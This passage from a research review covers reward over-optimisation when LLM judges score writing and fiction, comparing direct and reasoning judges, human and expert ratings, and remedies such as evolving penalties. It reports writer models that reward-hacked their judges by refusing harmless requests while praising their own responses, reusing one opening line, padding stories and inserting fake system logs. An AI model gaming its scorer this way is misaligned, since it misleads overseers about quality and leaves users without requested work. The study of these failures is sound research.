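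Each judge then trained three writer models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) by reinforcement learning for up to 1,200 steps, with eight answers to each request. At intervals, the judge and the gold scorer scored the writers' answers to 1,000 new requests.

### Direct judges and reversal

With direct judges of every size, gold scores rose and then fell, although most writer models eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, as Gao and colleagues' 2022 formulas would suggest.

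Liu and colleagues tried two remedies on the largest direct judge. They added a KL penalty at four strengths, and the gold score still fell each time. They also gave the judge a rubric that the gold scorer had written for each request. This raised the judge's agreement to 89.7, but the reversal still occurred.

Training against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters produced a very different curve. The gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, with no sign of a reversal. By that score alone, these judges appeared to have prevented over-optimisation.

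### High scores for worthless text

The researchers then read 100 outputs from the Llama model that the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had trained. In all of them, the model refused the task and endorsed its own response. One user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to become successful. The request was harmless and the original model could easily have answered it, but the trained model refused, and the gold scorer gave the refusal a 9.

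The gold scorer already had instructions to give very low marks to text crafted to get a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, adding warnings about this particular behaviour, but the scorer still failed to catch it.

The same kind of text did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different requests and a different judge, GPT-4.1. The benchmark compares each answer with a baseline model's and reports a style-adjusted win rate. The table includes a second Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. Its outputs also contained claims about their own quality.

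| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

The other models in the table are old, but all of them were far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 chose the Llama models' texts over the baseline more often than it chose its own answers over the baseline. Before the adjustment for style, the pairwise version won 99.2% of the creative-writing comparisons. The adjustment lowered that figure but left the model in second place, because it corrects for style but not for whether the text does what the user asked.

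Earlier sections described how gold scorers might hide a decline because they share a reward model's biases. This is an extreme case. Human ratings would almost certainly have shown a reversal, as this report defines it, while the gold scorer's ratings rose steadily. Nobody had readers rate the texts at each stage, so the step at which the texts became worthless is unknown. The sudden acceleration in scores after step 700 is a plausible sign of it, and some of the slow improvement before then may have been real.

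The reasoning judges' training may be part of the explanation. They had copied the gold scorer's reasoning, so they may also have copied its blind spots, in which case text that exploited the judge would also exploit the gold scorer. The ablations fit this explanation, because when the researchers trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the copying stage, the gold score reversed as it had with direct judges. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and also gave the same texts high marks.

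The failure also depended on the writer model. The two Qwen writer models did not do as well on Arena-Hard-V2, which the researchers attribute to differences between the original models. A developer who tested only those two might have missed how badly the benchmark could fail. But anyone who read a handful of the Llama model's outputs would have noticed the problem, so even a very small human check would have been worthwhile.

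### Judges of short stories

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, reports the other experiment, which used short stories. Their gold scorer was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from the LitBench collection to pick the story with more votes. On 1,000 other pairs, it matched the votes 79% of the time. Unlike gpt-oss-120b in the first experiment, it output its choice without reasoning first.

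The gold scorer then labelled about 22,000 further pairs, which the researchers used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained direct judges to reproduce the scorer's verdicts. They trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, rewarding a correct final verdict regardless of the reasoning behind it. At 4 billion parameters, this training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy on new pairs from 60.0% to 83.2%. At every size, the reasoning judge was more accurate than the direct one.

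The researchers trained the writer models with a version of DPO that uses newly generated text. At each step, the writer model produced two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. The researchers dropped pairs for which the two verdicts contradicted each other and trained the model on the rest before it wrote stories for the next step.

Every ten steps, the gold scorer compared the writer model's stories with others, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale:

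P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means that the gold scorer would choose A's story about 64% of the time.

The table shows how much higher the gold rating peaked with a direct judge than with a reasoning judge of the same size.

| Writer model | Judge | Direct judge's lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
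| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Direct judges trained the better writer model in seven of the eight settings, according to the gold scorer's ratings. Their average lead across all eight was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals account only for chance in the comparisons, not for variation between repeated training runs.

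Ratings also fell less with direct judges, dropping an average of 60 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 130 for reasoning judges. At those gaps, the gold scorer would rate a story from the peak above one from the end of training about 59% of the time with a direct judge and 68% with a reasoning judge.

Larger writer models peaked sooner when trained with a reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion one at around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a larger writer model may exploit a judge's weaknesses earlier. A larger model may also change more with each step, which would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that writer models of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

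### Stories that open with the same line

Stories with high gold ratings could still be very similar to one another. When the direct judge and the writer model had 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories had the same opening line when the gold rating peaked. These stories also repeated more lines than those from a writer trained with the matching reasoning judge, though writers trained with either kind of judge converged somewhat on a common style.

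The gold scorer could hardly have detected this repetition, because it compared only two stories at a time, both written for the same prompt. An opening line that improves a story's chances in one comparison can be reused in every story without penalty. Human raters who each read a single pair would have the same difficulty. The repetition only becomes obvious when someone reads several stories in a row, as a user of a writing assistant would. Measuring it requires a statistic on the whole collection, such as the percentage of stories that have the same first line.

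As a check on the gold ratings, a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared peak stories in two of the eight settings. It preferred the story from the writer model trained with the direct judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%. This result does not settle which kind of judge trained the better writer.

The audit gives more information about the size of the advantage. The table compares the second judge's results with the win rates that the gold ratings imply.

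| Judge size | Win rate implied by the gold ratings | Second judge's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68% | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29% to 58% |
| 14B | 82% | 25 of 40 (63%) | 47% to 76% |

In both settings the implied rate lies above the interval, so the second judge evidently didn't share the gold scorer's strong preference. In the 4B row, the setting with the repeated opening line, the second judge leaned the other way. Part of the difference may come from the method. The researchers picked each model's peak by its gold rating, which favours snapshots that the gold scorer overrated, and the second judge had different instructions and saw each pair in only one order. The second judge also came from the same model family as the gold scorer, so even close agreement would have been weak evidence about human readers.

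### Why the two experiments disagree about reasoning

The most important difference is probably how the reasoning judges learned to reason. Liu and colleagues' successful judges learned by copying the gold scorer's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' gold scorer answered directly, without reasoning, so their judges learned only from whether the final verdict was right. The closest equivalent in Liu and colleagues' experiment is the group of reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, and those also led to reversal. The two experiments therefore largely agree when similarly trained judges are compared.

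Liu and colleagues also trained three versions of their 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning of different lengths, and longer reasoning worked better. The version that wrote about 43 tokens before its score led to a severe reversal in the gold score. The version that wrote about 200 tokens did better, but only the one that wrote nearly 1,000 kept the gold score rising reliably. The judge's size mattered too. A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters delayed the decline and made it milder but did not prevent it.

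In both experiments, the gold scorer gave higher scores to writer models trained by judges of its own format. The gold scorer gpt-oss-120b reasoned before scoring and gave higher scores to writers trained by reasoning judges, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored directly and gave higher scores to those trained by direct judges. This may be a coincidence, but if judges with the same format tend to make the same mistakes, each gold scorer would overrate text that exploits judges of its own format.

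Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on stories by people may have little influence on how a judge rates the unusual stories that optimisation produces. The judge's ratings would then reflect the preferences of the model it started from, and direct judges might agree with a direct gold scorer for reasons unrelated to quality. The researchers propose comparing the gold scorer with its original version on early and late stories, but they haven't done so. One of their results counts against the idea that a shared format alone explains the agreement. Before any fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter judge trained a better writer model when it reasoned than when it scored directly, with a peak of 542 against 476. After fine-tuning, the direct version led by 961 to 803 with the same gold scorer.

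The experiments also applied different amounts of optimisation pressure. A full run involved at least 1.2 million answers in the first experiment and about 180,000 stories in the second. The steep rise in the first came late, so training in the second may have ended before the models could discover anything similar. The training methods and tasks also differed. Liu and colleagues instructed their judges to consider harmlessness, and a refusal is sometimes the right answer to a general request. Because a refusal is never a good short story, the strategy that worked in the first experiment would probably have been harder to find in the second.

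Neither study justifies a general rule about whether judges should reason. An experiment could settle the question by training both kinds of judge for both kinds of gold scorer and having people read the results, but nobody has run it yet.

### Accuracy on fixed texts and value in training

In both experiments, a judge's accuracy on fixed texts poorly predicted what happened when it was used to train a writer model. The table ranks six of Liu and colleagues' judges by their agreement with the gold scorer.

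| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reversal |
| Reasoning, 8B, copied the gold scorer's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | Reversal |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reversal |
| Reasoning, 4B, copied the gold scorer's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reversal |

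Training against the most accurate judge in the table led to a reversal in the gold score, and two judges with almost identical agreement, 86.0 and 85.9, led to opposite results. Where the gold score "kept rising", the text was worthless, so none of the judges in the table would have been a good choice for a developer who wanted useful answers.

Raychev and colleagues found something similar when they compared versions of a single judge. They saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a writer model. The version from step 250 trained a better writer model than the version from step 300, even though it matched the gold scorer on fewer of the fixed pairs of human-written stories (79.2% against 82.3%).

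One reason is that the fixed pairs were stories by people, whereas in training the judge assesses the writer model's own stories, which change as the model learns. Another is that some errors affect training more than others. When a judge picks the wrong story from a pair, DPO trains the writer model towards that story, by an amount that depends on the pair. Two judges that are wrong equally often can therefore produce very different writer models.

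### Errors that do no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, take this further and prove that some scoring errors can speed up learning. In their simplified setting, training raises the weight of each possible answer at a rate of

p × (r − r̄),

where p is the answer's current probability, r its reward, and r̄ the average reward of the writer model's answers. An answer gains quickly if it is already common, even if a rarer one is better.

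The table gives a worked example with three possible answers. The rewards come from one of the paper's simulations, and the probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push from true reward | Reward with an error | Push with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.016 | 1.0 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.20 | 0.8 | +0.284 | −1.0 | −0.004 |
| Poor | 0.79 | −1.0 | −0.300 | −1.0 | −0.016 |

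With the true rewards, the mediocre answer gains probability more than 17 times as fast as the excellent one and soon becomes the writer model's usual output. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the excellent answer is very rare, and progress towards it almost stops. The proof shows that this delay can be arbitrarily long. If the scorer wrongly treats the mediocre answer as terrible, only the excellent answer gains probability, and the writer model learns it without the delay. This error helps training, but it would count against the scorer on a fixed test set.

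A judge's error is dangerous when it gives a high score to a bad answer that the writer model can easily produce. Other errors make little difference. If an answer scores below the writer model's current average, training already discourages it, so its exact score hardly matters. The exact score also hardly matters for answers that the writer model almost never produces.

Shang and colleagues used these results to design a measure of accuracy that ignores a ranking error if the worse answer scores below the writer model's average. They then trained four small writer models against 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate gold scorer. The new measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. One reason for the weak correlation may be that the theory covers a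 much simpler model than a real language model, with one prompt and no sampling noise.

### Ties between answers

An accurate judge can still provide too little information if it gives many answers the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore records how often a judge's scores tie. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs (54%) are ties, and the scores give no reason to prefer any of those six answers to another.

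Whole-number scores make ties common. Liu and colleagues avoided most ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, instead of taking the most likely score. If a judge gives a probability of 60% to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 7, the answer receives 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6. Another answer might receive 7.9, although the most likely score for both is 8.

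### Choosing a judge

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that measures reward models' accuracy on fixed texts, strongly predicts how well they select the best of several answers. It is less useful for predicting how well they work in reinforcement learning, which the paper found also depends on whether the reward model and the writer model descend from the same original model. A single ranking of reward models therefore can't be right for every writer model.

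How well a scorer's accuracy predicts the result of optimisation also depends on the pairs used to test it. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by gold score and paired them in different combinations. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive on pairs of middling and poor answers. For reinforcement learning, it was most predictive on pairs of very good and middling answers, presumably because the writer model soon produces few poor answers and the scorer has to rank the rest. A judge could therefore score highly on a benchmark full of easy comparisons without being tested on the distinctions it will have to make later in training.

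Some evidence also favours accurate judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small writer models on school maths problems, using an answer key in place of the gold scorer so that persuasive writing could not affect the gold score. The judges were given only the problem and the proposed solution, and had to assess whether the final answer was correct.

The judges accepted more of the writer models' answers as training went on, but accuracy on new problems didn't clearly improve with any judge. A Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 57% of the smaller writer model's answers at the start and 91% after 150 steps, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With an OLMo 2 judge of 1 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 2%. The accepted mistakes were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary error, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 and getting 31.

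To test whether the judges had prevented improvement, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger writer model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by about five percentage points. The smaller one showed no clear improvement, so its failure to improve under the judges may have had another cause, such as the short training run.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before the writer's training accepted fewer wrong answers after it. Across 12 combinations of judge and writer model, the rank correlation between this initial ability and how badly training fooled the judge was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less. The table shows the three largest judges, each paired with the smaller writer model. Initial discrimination is the chance that a judge scores a random correct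 answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Initial discrimination | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% |

The three judges' initial discrimination scores ranked them in the right order, but the last two differed by only 0.013 on that measure and by 13 points in the share of wrong answers they later accepted. Even the best judge accepted almost half of the wrong answers. The judges answered with a single word, without reasoning or fine-tuning, and every problem had one correct answer, whereas a judge of fiction has no equivalent of an answer key.

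## Fiction judged by professional writers and by scorers

Two careful readers can disagree about a short story without either being wrong, so a scorer of fiction can only be accurate relative to some group of readers. The choice of group matters because professional writers and general readers often prefer different texts.

### A reward model trained on professional edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on LAMP, a collection of 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and professional writers then edited. They treated the edited version of each paragraph as the better one, and each version also has a quality score from 1 to 10. An edited pair differs only where a professional writer saw a problem, whereas the two texts in an ordinary comparison can differ in many ways and may both be bad.

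The model was trained on 1,000 of these pairs, both to pick the better of two paragraphs and to predict the score of a single one. On a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons from five collections, it picked the better text 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o. In one example, a language model rated its own imitation of the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux above her original paragraph and described the imitation as emotionally deep.

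The new model's lead depends on which collections the average includes. One of them pairs paragraphs from *The New Yorker* with imitations by language models, and counts the published version as better although nobody compared the two. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text and doesn't assess quality, got every pair right. The new model beat o3 on this collection and on a held-out part of LAMP, the dataset that supplied the new model's training data. o3 did as well or better on the other three.

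The researchers also tested their model with best-of-n selection. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 short drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing, and versions of both models fine-tuned on LAMP produced 20 edits of each draft. For each draft, three of nine professional writers ranked the original, a random edit and the highest-scoring edit.

The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The writers and the reward model agreed on 66% of comparisons, and agreement grew with the difference in score. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring version 55% of the time when the two scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart.

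By the shortcut formula, choosing the best of 20 is about 2 nats of optimisation, and at that level the experts judged that the text had improved. The benefit of selection may be slightly larger than the comparison with random edits suggests, because the researchers had already removed edits that scored below the draft, so the random edits had also been filtered by score. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen with thousands of candidates or with reinforcement learning, which eventually made Stiennon and colleagues' summaries worse.

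In a later analysis, the researchers added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors to the training data, each with a score of 10. The retrained model gave work by such authors a median score of 8.9, and gave text that language models wrote from a brief prompt between 4.8 and 6.6. The scores of 10 were based on the authors' reputations, so the results show that the model can recognise this kind of prose but are not independent evidence that readers would prefer it.

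### Choices between competent texts

Scorers can often tell good writing from bad by spotting errors. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that shortcut in *Beyond Correctness*. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in genres from poetry to advertising. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automated filter discarded those with serious errors. Eleven annotators experienced in judging creative writing trained for eight hours, then rated the remaining texts from 0 (unusable) to 3 (good enough to publish). The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the ratings were at least a point apart, and the texts didn't differ greatly in length.

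On average, four standard reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time, and 14 LLM judges did so 53.9% of the time. The paper contrasts these averages with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning first, but that figure comes from one model in one language.

| Scorer | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models, average of four | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning reward model, DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
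| Reasoning reward model, DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| Reasoning reward model, Qwen2.5 7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| LLM judge, Doubao 1.5 Pro | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| LLM judge, o3 | 48.1% | 42.0% |

Across both languages, the three reasoning models average 64.6%, which is 12 points above the standard reward models. Reasoning can't fully explain their higher average, because two of the three differ by 25 points in English even though they belong to the same series and each have 7 billion parameters. LLM judges that reason also did no better than those that don't.

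Individual scorers also differed from the averages near 50%. One standard reward model was right on 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs, far above chance. In Chinese, o3 scored well below chance, meaning it tended to prefer the texts the annotators had rated lower. A scorer that guesses gives an optimiser no useful signal, but one with a contrary preference would push a writer model towards text that annotators rate lower.

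Some of the benchmark's figures should be read with caution. The standard deviation of length in English was 1,802 for preferred texts and 593 for rejected ones, which would be impossible if the two texts in every pair were about equally long. Two of the four standard reward models have identical English results in seven of eight genres. This looks like a copying error, though leaving one of them out raises the overall average only to 53.5%. The paper also emphasises large differences between genres, but the standard models' lowest and highest results on Chinese poetry, 18.2% and 81.8%, appear to be 2 and 9 correct answers out of only 11.

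### Stories with more votes on Reddit

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses readers' votes as the standard. Its stories come from a Reddit forum where people write in response to prompts, and it also supplied the judges in the short-story experiment in the previous section. A story may have more votes because it has been visible for longer, so the researchers paired stories such that the more popular one was always newer. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with similar vote counts. In the remaining pairs, the more popular story was the longer one 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A reward model trained without this last step strongly preferred longer stories.

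The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of 2,480 test pairs. Reward models trained on 43,827 older pairs reached 78%. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained a model to explain its choice first, imitating explanations by GPT-4.1. Together with Ying and colleagues' mixed results, this gives little support to the idea that reasoning generally improves judgements of fiction.

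Agreement was much lower on stories by language models. The researchers generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and asked 46 crowd workers to compare the stories that a trained reward model ranked highest and lowest. The workers preferred the highest-ranked story in only 56.4% of comparisons, although stories at opposite ends of the ranking should have been easier to tell apart than an ordinary pair. The figure may be low because stories by a language model are more alike than stories by different people.

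The researchers also ran their best reward model on Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's benchmark. The table compares this model's results with those of the model trained on professional edits and two LLM judges.

| Texts compared | Source of the verdict | Trained on edits | Trained on Reddit votes | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* paragraphs and machine imitations | Assumed: the author wins | 99.8% | 50.2% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
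| *New Yorker* stories and machine stories | Experts | 80.6% | 47.2% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| Machine drafts and edited versions (LAMP) | Experts | 72.6% | 47.8% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Award-winning authors and student imitations | Assumed: the author wins | 67.3% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| Chatbot Arena answers | Voters | 51.0% | 53.8% | 59.6% | 55.4% |

The model trained on edits predicted voters' choices no better than chance, and the model trained on votes predicted experts' choices no better than chance. This could mean that experts and voters have different tastes, but unfamiliar text may also have contributed. The vote-trained model was trained only on stories written by people, and on the one collection without any machine-written text, it did as well as the model trained on edits. None of the scorers did well on Chatbot Arena, so the votes there may be too noisy to predict.

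### General readers and language models against the experts

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) compares ratings of the same stories by experts, non-experts and language models. Sixty people and 60 language models wrote stories of about five sentences that had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The two expert raters were psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing, and so were less qualified than the professional writers in the other studies. The table gives the average creativity ratings on a five-point scale.

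| Judges | Stories by people | Stories by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts, five per story | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The researchers then predicted the ratings from automatic measures of each story. The experts' ratings rose with semantic diversity, which is how far a story's meaning was from that of other stories with the same three words. Non-experts' and language models' ratings fell with semantic diversity and rose with the number of different words in the story. Novelty, another automatic measure of originality, is based on how unrelated the words within a story are, and it had no clear relationship with the experts' ratings.

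This analysis doesn't separate originality from authorship. The machine stories were longer and more alike, and the calculation didn't control for who wrote each story, so raters who preferred human stories would also appear to reward diversity. The experts identified the author as human or machine 94% of the time and may have marked down stories they recognised as machine-written. The non-experts were right 81% of the time but still rated the machine stories higher.

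Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found a similar split with better-qualified experts. The 28 experts had trained on leading American postgraduate creative writing programmes, and the 516 general readers were college-educated. Both groups compared excerpts of up to 450 words in which trained writers and language models imitated well-known authors, without knowing which were machine-written. The table shows how often each group thought the machine excerpt was better written.

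| Machine excerpts from | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Models given instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

The first row is converted from the published odds ratios. The ratio for experts, 0.13, is the odds of choosing a machine excerpt divided by the odds of choosing a human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing a machine excerpt. Those odds are therefore 0.36, which is a probability of 27%. The paper describes the experts' preference for human writing as six- to eight-fold, but they chose it a little under three times as often as machine writing. The same conversion reproduces the probabilities the paper gives for the second row.

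Experts slightly preferred the fine-tuned excerpts, so they evidently don't reject machine-written fiction regardless of style. Before fine-tuning, they were less likely to choose an excerpt the more confidently Pangram identified it as machine-written, and clichés accounted for part of that relationship. Pangram detected 97% of the excerpts from ordinary prompting but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. A scorer that penalises typical machine phrasing could therefore match experts well on ordinary chatbot prose but have little basis for judging text from a model that no longer uses such phrasing.

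Predictability may be one of the qualities that experts dislike. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave 28 models the beginnings of published and workshop stories and compared the sentences they wrote next with the originals. The writers' sentences were consistently less predictable, and the difference was larger for models trained to follow instructions than for the base models they came from. Less predictable writing also tended to have higher quality scores, though the scores levelled off for the least predictable writing.

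In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that language models produce kitsch because of how developers train them. This would explain why machine stories often rate well in controlled studies but can seem hollow. After allowing for what each reader meant by "kitsch", they found that readers considered machine stories kitschier than human ones. A single quality rating might not record that reaction.

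### Nonsense in a literary style

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports a more extreme failure. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate short passages for literary quality. He started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera, and added bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon until the text was almost meaningless. The models gave high ratings to phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", even with reasoning switched on.

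The result resembles e-rater's high scores for BABEL's nonsense essays. Unlike e-rater, a language model can usually explain what a sentence means, so its high ratings are harder to excuse. Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, and later noticed that the models' output described some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He suspects that OpenAI had trained the models to recognise the phrases, which would be as narrow a fix as ETS's BABEL detector.

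The article reports no human ratings of the same passages. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge who was not involved, doubts that people are very different from automated scorers. The non-experts' ratings of five-sentence stories somewhat support his doubt, although those stories, unlike the passages, made sense.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

If readers disagree with one another, even a perfect scorer will sometimes disagree with an individual reader. In Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's study, agreement on writing quality had a kappa of 0.41 among experts and only 0.08 among general readers, for the excerpts from ordinary prompting. A simple model converts these figures into limits on a scorer's accuracy. Suppose everyone in a group has the same underlying preference, but each reader follows it only with probability a and otherwise picks the other text. If the two options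 are equally common, then

κ = (2a − 1)², so a = (1 + √κ) / 2.

| Readers | Kappa | Highest possible agreement with one reader | With a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.41 | 82% | 91% |
| General readers | 0.08 | 64% | 71% |

Noise among experts therefore can't explain why standard reward models were right only 53% of the time on WritingPreferenceBench, especially as that benchmark kept only pairs on which most annotators agreed. Noise could explain much more with general readers. The LitBench reward model agreed with crowd workers 56.4% of the time, which is well below its 78% on Reddit votes but not far below a limit of 64%. These comparisons are rough because the figures come from different texts and readers.

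The calculation also assumes that everyone in a group has the same taste. Suppose instead that 64% of general readers always preferred the machine excerpt and the other 36% always preferred the human one. Kappa would again be 0.08, yet nobody would be choosing at random. Researchers would have to ask the same people to judge the same pairs twice to distinguish inconsistent readers from readers with different tastes.

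In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that differences in taste matter. They took judgements from 101 readers in five earlier studies and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from 17 features of the text. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes develop and emotions change. But each study had only one kind of reader, and the studies used different stories, so some of the apparent difference in taste may come from the texts.

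Experts also differ from one another, and their accounts of what they value may not help to predict their verdicts. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model reproduce nine experts' scores for business proposals. Without any adaptation, it matched one expert's exact scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. The researchers then adapted it using each expert's professional background. When they added the expert's stated criteria, accuracy fell for seven of the nine. The experts had described their criteria after scoring, and business proposals are not fiction, but the result is a reason for caution about building a scorer from what experts say they want.

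Researchers who report human ratings of fiction should therefore state who the readers were and how well they agreed. If the aim is literary quality, professional writers are the better standard, because they agree with one another more and are less easily impressed by ornate wording. If the aim is to please a general audience, general readers should judge instead, though a reliable estimate needs many more readers for each text. Researchers who track optimisation also need the same kind of reader at every stage. Switching from experts to general readers would raise the machine's share of wins from 27% to 57% on the same excerpts from ordinary prompting.

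## Attempts to keep scorers and readers in agreement during training

Most of the remedies described so far change the scorer only before training starts, for example by combining several reward models into an ensemble or retraining one on counter-examples. The scorer then stays the same while the writer model changes. In 2026, four teams tried to keep the scorer accurate throughout training, or to tie the training to writing by experts. All four reported better writing, but they relied mostly on other models to judge it, and only two had people judge any of the optimised text.

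### Penalties written as faults appear

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, left the reward model unchanged and subtracted points for new faults as they appeared. Every five training steps, a large language model called GLM 5.2 received 32 of the writer model's latest texts, labelled as above or below the average reward for their prompt. It looked for faults that the reward model seemed to encourage, and the system added at most one new penalty to its list. A smaller model then checked every text against the list, and the score used in training was

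R = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

By the Bradley–Terry formula, one penalty cancels a reward-model lead that predicts 62% of people would prefer the text, and four penalties cancel a lead that predicts 88%. A fault therefore counts heavily against a text, but the text can still win if the reward model scores it much higher than the alternatives. A penalty was removed from the list once none of the sampled texts triggered it.

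In the creative-writing run, the reward model came from LitBench, which used Reddit votes as its standard. The writer model had 35 billion parameters and trained for 200 steps of 512 stories each, or about 100,000 stories. The table lists some of the penalties.

| Step | Fault |
|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself |
| 15 | Garbled fragments, such as stray Chinese characters in mid-sentence |
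| 25 | Stories well over 2,000 words, with extra scenes and epilogues |
| 40 | Stakes that escalate to a cosmic scale |
| 45 | Stories over 2,500 words that continue past their natural ending |
| 95 | Opponents who change their minds after one short speech |
| 135 | A twist in which the hero's guilty act turns out to have saved lives |
| 175 | Fake system logs and classified documents in the middle of the story |

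The length penalty from step 25 had evidently dropped off the list, because a reworded version appeared at step 45. The reward model still gave high scores to the same texts, so the writer model could return to an old fault whenever its penalty was dropped. GLM 5.2 had some help finding padding because its instructions named length inflation as a typical fault, but they didn't mention garbled text or cosmic stakes.

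The researchers measured quality with EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a benchmark that scores stories from 0 to 100. The last column gives the reward model's average score between steps 150 and 200.

| Training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
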